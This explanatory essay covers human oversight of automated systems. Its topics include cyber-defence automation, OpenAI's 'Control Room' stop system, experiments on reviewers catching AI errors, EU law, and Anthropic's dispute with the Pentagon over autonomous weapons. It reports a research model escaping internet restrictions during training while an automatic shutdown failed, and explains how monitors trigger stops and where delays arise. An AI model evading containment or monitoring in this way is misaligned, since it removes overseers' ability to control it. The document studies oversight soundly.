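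Fixing software flaws is also becoming too much work for people. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. If each patch took 20 minutes to check, a thousand would take one person more than eight working weeks.

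A defender who makes a mistake can break the system they are trying to protect. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this argument in a September post, which Martin (2026) covered in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can cut off a company's staff. To some board members, Chismon wrote, a botched defence would look much like an attack. Success is also harder to measure in defence, so an automated system gets no clear signal that it did the right thing. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

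The best-known example of such harm came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update meant to help its software recognise new threats. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software received the update anyway, because their settings didn't apply to that type of file. The update had passed an automated check that contained a bug.

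Having a person approve the update for each computer would have been impractical, but CrowdStrike could easily have sent it to one per cent of customers first. That would have limited the damage to perhaps 85,000 computers if the company had noticed the crashes before continuing. CrowdStrike adopted gradual releases afterwards.

The NCSC's test for automating an action covers its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Invented figures show why the answer varies between actions. Suppose an alarm is right one time in five. Disconnecting an employee's laptop by mistake wastes $200 of work, while leaving a real intruder there until someone wakes up costs $50,000. Acting at once saves an average of $10,000 per alarm and wastes $160, so the software should act immediately. For a bank's payment system, suppose a mistaken shutdown costs $5 million and a delay costs $10 million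 if the intruder is real. Acting at once then saves an average of $2 million per alarm but wastes $4 million, so it is better to wake someone up.

Britain is pursuing automation despite Chismon's warning. The NCSC is building *Cyber Shield* (2026), a programme of AI agents to detect, analyse and respond to attacks. It also intends to use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

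### Stopping an AI agent within 35 seconds

AI companies need reliable stops for their own agents too. On 20 September 2026 a research model at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

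In November the company described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works roughly like this:

1. A monitoring model examines what another model is doing and the reasoning it writes down. If it detects a problem, it can alert staff or order a stop itself, depending on the risk.
2. The order goes to Control Room with the number of the job.
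3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether it still has permission.
4. If Control Room has cancelled the job, the software refuses. If Control Room has itself broken down or someone has tampered with it, the software also refuses.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because a cancelled job can briefly keep using stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. The system already covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models.

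Thirty-five seconds is much better than two and a half hours, and at Knight's average rate of loss, a delay that long would have cost about $6 million. But the 35 seconds are counted only from the moment a person or an automated system decides to intervene. In September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes, so even a perfect stop would have left the model running for most of that time. Stopping the model also doesn't undo what it has already done outside the company's systems.

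A system that will not run when its controls fail suits a research laboratory, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes computing time. Such a system would be dangerous in a ship's missile defences, which the crew may need most when other equipment has failed. Attack drones could be designed to turn back or crash somewhere empty when they lose their link, and at most the drone would be lost. Drones with terminal guidance instead continue the attack.

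## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A person who reviews a target list or X-ray reports has to judge every item, whereas an automatic stop cuts off a faulty machine without anyone judging each of its decisions. Review helps only if the reviewer notices the wrong answers and leaves the right ones alone. Nobody may ever find out which answers were wrong in a war, but researchers running an experiment know from the start, so they can count both the errors that reviewers catch and the errors they add.

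### Errors caught and correct answers lost

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two answers, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors but also overturns 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. That leaves 70 of the original errors and adds 45 new ones, for a total of 115 wrong answers, 15 more than without a reviewer.

The reviewer makes things worse because there are nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so overturning even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors. To make up for this, the reviewer would have to catch 45 per cent of the wrong ones.

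But the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. The table shows the net benefit of review, which is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes. In every row, the reviewer overturns 45 correct answers.

| Share of errors caught | Errors that remain | Net benefit if both mistakes cost 1 | Net benefit if a missed error costs 5 | Net benefit if a lost correct answer costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
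| 10% | 90 | −35 | +5 | −215 |
| 30% | 70 | −15 | +105 | −195 |
| 60% | 40 | +15 | +255 | −165 |
| 90% | 10 | +45 | +405 | −135 |

A wrong strike usually does more harm than a missed opportunity. If it does five times as much, even a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of the errors is worth having. In a mass missile attack on a warship, rejecting a correct warning may do more harm than acting on a false one, because it could sink the ship. In that case, no reviewer in the table is worth having.

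Review also becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer catches three errors and loses about 50 correct answers. The review is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least roughly 17 times as much harm as a lost correct answer. This comparison leaves out the reviewer's time, nearly 17 hours at a minute per recommendation.

### Are people and AI better together?

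Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer approves a target.

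The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

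Combining people and AI also hurt performance on average when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as when an officer approves or rejects a target. Performance improved slightly in tasks such as writing or making images, but that gain came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

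Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. Performance was better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents chose and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the earlier analysis, done by hand on almost entirely different experiments, found the same pattern.

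### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Few of these experiments were military. One that did have a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described to them as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

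People's reliance on the AI first rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

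Some of the advice was correct, however, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants also did barely better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Many had good reason to doubt their own judgment, so the results are better evidence about beginners than about trained operators.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were about the same age and had been to university. The comparison used easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the trials counted, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the figures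 were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the trials counted, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. A low rate of automation bias does not by itself show good judgment, because someone who ignores the AI completely will never adopt its errors. Some evidence suggests that the cadets were not simply stubborn, since they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested, while the matched public changed theirs almost equally often either way.

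The two surveys took place three years apart, so the cadets' greater familiarity with AI may be partly due to when they were surveyed as well as to their training. They also took a twelve-minute quiz for a very small amount of course credit, in no physical danger and with no superior demanding more targets.

### Doctors who see the AI's answer

Medical experiments come closer to the conditions of high-risk work, because the participants are professionals whose mistakes can kill. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. Sometimes they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely a disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers took the combined opinion of five senior radiologists as the right answer.

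The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though they moved their estimates towards the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when its estimate strongly indicated that a disease was absent and did harm when its estimate was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight overall, and they treated them as independent evidence even though both they and the AI were assessing the same image. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia and the AI reports a moderate risk because of the same shadow, the radiologist may feel more certain despite having learned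 almost nothing new.

Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have beaten 86 per cent of the radiologists, so the AI's estimates contained useful information. But given how radiologists used these estimates, the best policy was to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. In the researchers' main example, radiologists took part in only about half the decisions under this policy, even where missing a disease was extremely serious, and they mostly did so without seeing the AI's estimate.

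Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 real scans after a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted almost all.

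The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking less carefully. Each was reading nearly twice as many scans a month, which would give them a reason to check less. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but many smaller errors might not show up in mortality figures. A falling rejection rate in a targeting headquarters would be just as hard to interpret, with no equivalent of patient records to consult.

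### Have newer models changed the result?

Large language models can discuss a whole case with a doctor instead of giving a single probability. In an early trial, access to one did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who used conventional resources. In a later trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. These clinicians scored 82 to 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources, but their scores were not significantly different from those of the AI alone.

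The benefit also varies with the tool and the doctor. In September 2026, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* reported on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The model saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

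*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors who have completed 20 hours of training in AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors assessed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's answers. That group scored significantly lower, even though all the doctors had studied the tool's weaknesses and were free to ignore it.

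Newer models have made doctors more accurate in some trials, but where researchers also tested the AI by itself, doctors using AI still did not reliably beat it. The evidence lags behind the technology, since the trial in Pakistan used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only experiments that had already passed peer review. Stronger models could well make the problem worse, because in the 2020–23 experiments, giving a person the final say hurt performance most where the AI was better at the task.

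### What helps a reviewer

Reviewers who approve a machine's output in a few seconds need more time, but more time alone is not enough. In the aircraft experiment, people were three to four percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. The radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, about eight times as long as Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name in Gaza, but the AI did not help them on average.

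The reviewers gained more from information that the AI lacked. A radiologist who knows a patient's history can notice that the AI's estimate makes no sense for that patient, while one who has only the X-ray is mostly repeating the AI's work. Similarly, an officer who approves strikes would gain more from a recent report by someone near the target than from another look at the photograph that the software has already classified.

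There is little evidence that reviewers do better when they form their own judgment before seeing the machine's, though the idea is sensible and many people recommend it. In the trial with 70 clinicians, those who assessed the case first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in the aircraft experiments always answered first, and some still followed wrong advice they could have checked. Recording a first answer does let supervisors see how often each reviewer changes it and whether the changes are improvements.

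The cadets' results suggest that training helps some people resist bad advice, but a course on AI's weaknesses did not make the doctors in Pakistan immune to it. Skill at the task may matter more. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who identified none correctly. The bird experiment also suggests that people need to be good at a task to review it well.

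None of these experiments tested the effect of having authority to refuse, because participants could always reject the advice without getting into trouble. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can cause harm by instructing its staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system this way before the 2003 shootdowns. A soldier who follows such an instruction is not showing automation bias, and training that soldier further would not solve the problem.

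### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

| What may help a reviewer | What Article 14 requires |
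|---|---|
| Enough time | No minimum |
| Independent information | Overseers must be able to interpret the output, but it does not call for a separate source of evidence |
| Judging first | Nothing |
| Training | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do |
| Authority to refuse | Overseers must be able to ignore, override or stop the system |

The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. If each reviewer independently caught 30 per cent of false matches, together they would catch 51 per cent. They would also block more correct matches than one reviewer would, and the gain would be much smaller if both relied on the same blurred photograph.

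Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the causes of automation bias do not fit the way the Act divides responsibility between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. For example, a provider can design a clear screen, but a hospital decides how many scans a doctor must read in an hour. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, which seems too narrow because the cadets rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice, and the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

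None of this applies to a targeting system built only for war, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For the high-risk systems the Act does cover, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

### Remove the reviewer or make the review real

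Some people conclude from this evidence that weak reviewers should be removed. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, disputes the usual view that doctors with AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be a cheap substitute. It argues for AI alone in the parts of medicine that consist of thinking. One of its authors, the investor Vinod Khosla, has a financial interest in AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some of the evidence, including simulated exams in which an AI outperformed physicians. Such exams leave out much of what happens with a real patient.

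A more cautious approach to automation removes people only from the easy cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide those cases and sent the uncertain ones to people.

The earlier example shows why this can work. Suppose the AI is confident about 800 of its 1,000 recommendations and gets 16 of them wrong. It is unsure about the other 200 and gets 84 wrong. The reviewer, who catches 30 per cent of errors and overturns 5 per cent of correct answers, sees only the uncertain cases. They catch about 25 errors and wrongly overturn about six correct answers. That leaves 81 wrong answers, compared with 115 when the same person reviewed everything. The reviewer also has five times as long for each case.

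But 16 confident errors go through without human review. In a hospital, these might be cases of rare disease. In a war, an enemy has a strong incentive to cause such errors, by disguising a vehicle or by learning what makes the software confident. A commander who leaves the confident cases to the machine should therefore expect the error rate in those cases to rise.

Others argue that organisations have not yet given people a fair chance to do the job well. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, notes that many participants in the medical trials had never used advanced generative AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied to the JAMA essay that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. If practice,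 time and better information let the reviewer in the example catch 60 per cent of the errors and overturn only 2 per cent of the correct answers, reviewing everything would leave 58 wrong answers, compared with 81 from reviewing only the uncertain cases. But the organisation would lose much of the speed for which it bought the AI.

The argument for removing reviewers depends on measuring how well they perform. A targeting headquarters can measure how often its staff notice that software has labelled a truck as a tank, but usually not whether an officer was right to hold fire because of a crowd nearby, since nobody has a known correct answer to compare that decision with. If the software is better than people at recognising vehicles, a commander has good reason to stop asking officers to confirm the type of vehicle and have them find out who else is there instead.

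## Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons

Commanders normally decide which decisions to leave to software, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, limited that choice by contract. It refused to let the US military use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the Pentagon set out to remove Claude from military systems.

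Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had been good until then. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to use its AI across the department. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and officials had given the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes that the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

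These limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use. Monitoring software in the military version gave each request a risk score, but it could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider release of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, the emails show that they were fighting over guardrails, not access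 to the model. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. In a memo he described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The exchange became important in court, where Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond the limits themselves, and treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions.

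Even if it was offered, a phone call is a poor way to grant an exception in combat, when a crew may have only seconds to decide. The contract could instead have listed exceptions in advance, such as letting software fire at incoming missiles but not at vehicles or people. Stock exchanges also set their automatic limits in advance. A list would not have satisfied an official who rejected all limits on principle, but it would have dealt with the practical problem.

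The two sides also clashed over the operation of 3 January 2026 in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's use in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made him wonder whether the company might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use, and Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything the company did to stop it.

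Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

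Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received its formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never reached a deal.

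### Was Claude reliable enough?

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Language models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act without supervision. Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. In its public statement of 26 February, Anthropic accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology reliable enough.

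Language models gave inconsistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, which supports this caution. But those scenarios tested the models' advice, and Lin's account of the dispute gives no error rate for Claude controlling a weapon. Anthropic said it based its position on its own training and testing, so outsiders have to take the company's word for how unreliable the model would be.

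Measuring the error rate would take a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a system attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a wrong attack. To show that it happens less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. They have to repeat the trials for each new model.

The same arithmetic suggests a compromise in which the contract could have barred Claude from autonomous weapons until a version passed an agreed number of trials, run by testers both sides trusted. A flat exclusion instead lets Anthropic decide when the limit ends, which makes it easier for the Pentagon to say that a company is deciding how the country fights.

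Concerns about reliability do much less to justify excluding mass surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But its larger objection was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse.

### Could a supplier's limits stop an operation?

The government's argument starts with accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over Anthropic's executives. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is also practical. If ten suppliers each added their own exclusions to a connected system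 like Maven, an officer could not use it confidently without knowing what all ten contracts said.

Michael's memo went further and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. This claim failed in Lin's court. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. It cannot update Claude like ordinary software but has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. That may be so, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's AI.

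A model can still fail without anyone switching it off, because developers train models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. The government's case is most convincing here, because a refusal that wastes an afternoon in an office could get people killed during a raid.

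But accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed that danger, because signing a contract changes what the customer may do with the model without changing how the model behaves. A model trained to avoid violence might refuse a lawful order even under a contract with no restrictions, and a model with no such training would carry out a use that its contract prohibits. Testing the model on the missions it will support is the way to find out how it will behave. Government lawyers told Lin that they worried about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

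### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Includes manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
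| Does it require bad intent? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

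On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

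Lin's final ruling favored Anthropic on almost every point. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures would not work. The government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without first giving it a chance to respond. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

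She also pointed out that the government had acted as if it did not believe its own warnings. It had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model. The later discussions are stronger evidence than the threat. A military that depends on a supplier it distrusts might want to force that supplier to keep working until it can be replaced, but it has no obvious reason to seek new projects with a suspected saboteur.

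*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the opposing decision, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both had hinted at their view in May, when Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, and that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The court also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each version of Claude through training, and that although the company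 may be unable to reach the version already installed, the Pentagon cannot use that version forever. Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because the statutes are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, which did not bind it on the broader one. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the government may not enforce Trump's ban at other agencies or punish a contractor for using Claude in unrelated business.

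The judges' statements about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority in Washington concluded that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. The decisions do not formally conflict, because Lin was also ruling on the angry public posts by Trump and Hegseth. But Hegseth made both formal determinations on 3 March, and his reasons for them are unlikely to have differed much.

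### The dissent and the appeal

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress meant to include a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

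Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The phrase "any person" supports the majority, since it is plainly wider than "an adversary". But if ordinary training counts as manipulation, nearly every AI company does it, and little except the defense secretary's judgment separates an acceptable supplier from a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of the uncertainty this creates for contractors.

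On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November and recorded no settlement. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

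### What rival suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published part of the contract. Under the contract, the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would also run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearances.

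In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI replied to its critics that the deal had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's exclusion, because it prohibits only what the government's own rules already prohibit, and those rules do not require a person to approve each strike. A weapon that chose its own targets could therefore pass the Pentagon's review and comply with OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic's exclusion would rule it out. OpenAI said, however, that its contract fixed the rules as they stood when it was signed. This could matter a great deal, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive.

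OpenAI's technical terms are stronger than Anthropic's, which gave Anthropic no way to notice a violation. Cloud-only access also rules out some weapons in practice, because a drone cannot connect to a data centre once jamming has cut its radio link. But it does not stop the military from using a model at a headquarters to draw up the list of targets.

Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that lets the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Under the reported terms, the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. The oversight wording is close to the Pentagon's own standard of appropriate human judgment, so it probably rules out little that the Pentagon would otherwise do. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and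 Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

### Limits set by contract, by training and by law

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so if another model does the job as well, the military can still build an autonomous weapon with a different supplier. Anthropic's refusal did cause a delay, since the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. It also imposed a large cost, though much of that fell on Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

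Suppose four companies make good enough models and each has an even chance of refusing to supply them for autonomous weapons. The chance that all four refuse is one in 16. If fear of a designation cuts each company's chance of refusing to one in five, that chance falls to one in 625. Punishing one supplier therefore matters most because it can make the others less likely to refuse. It can also lead people at other companies to support the punished supplier, as when employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

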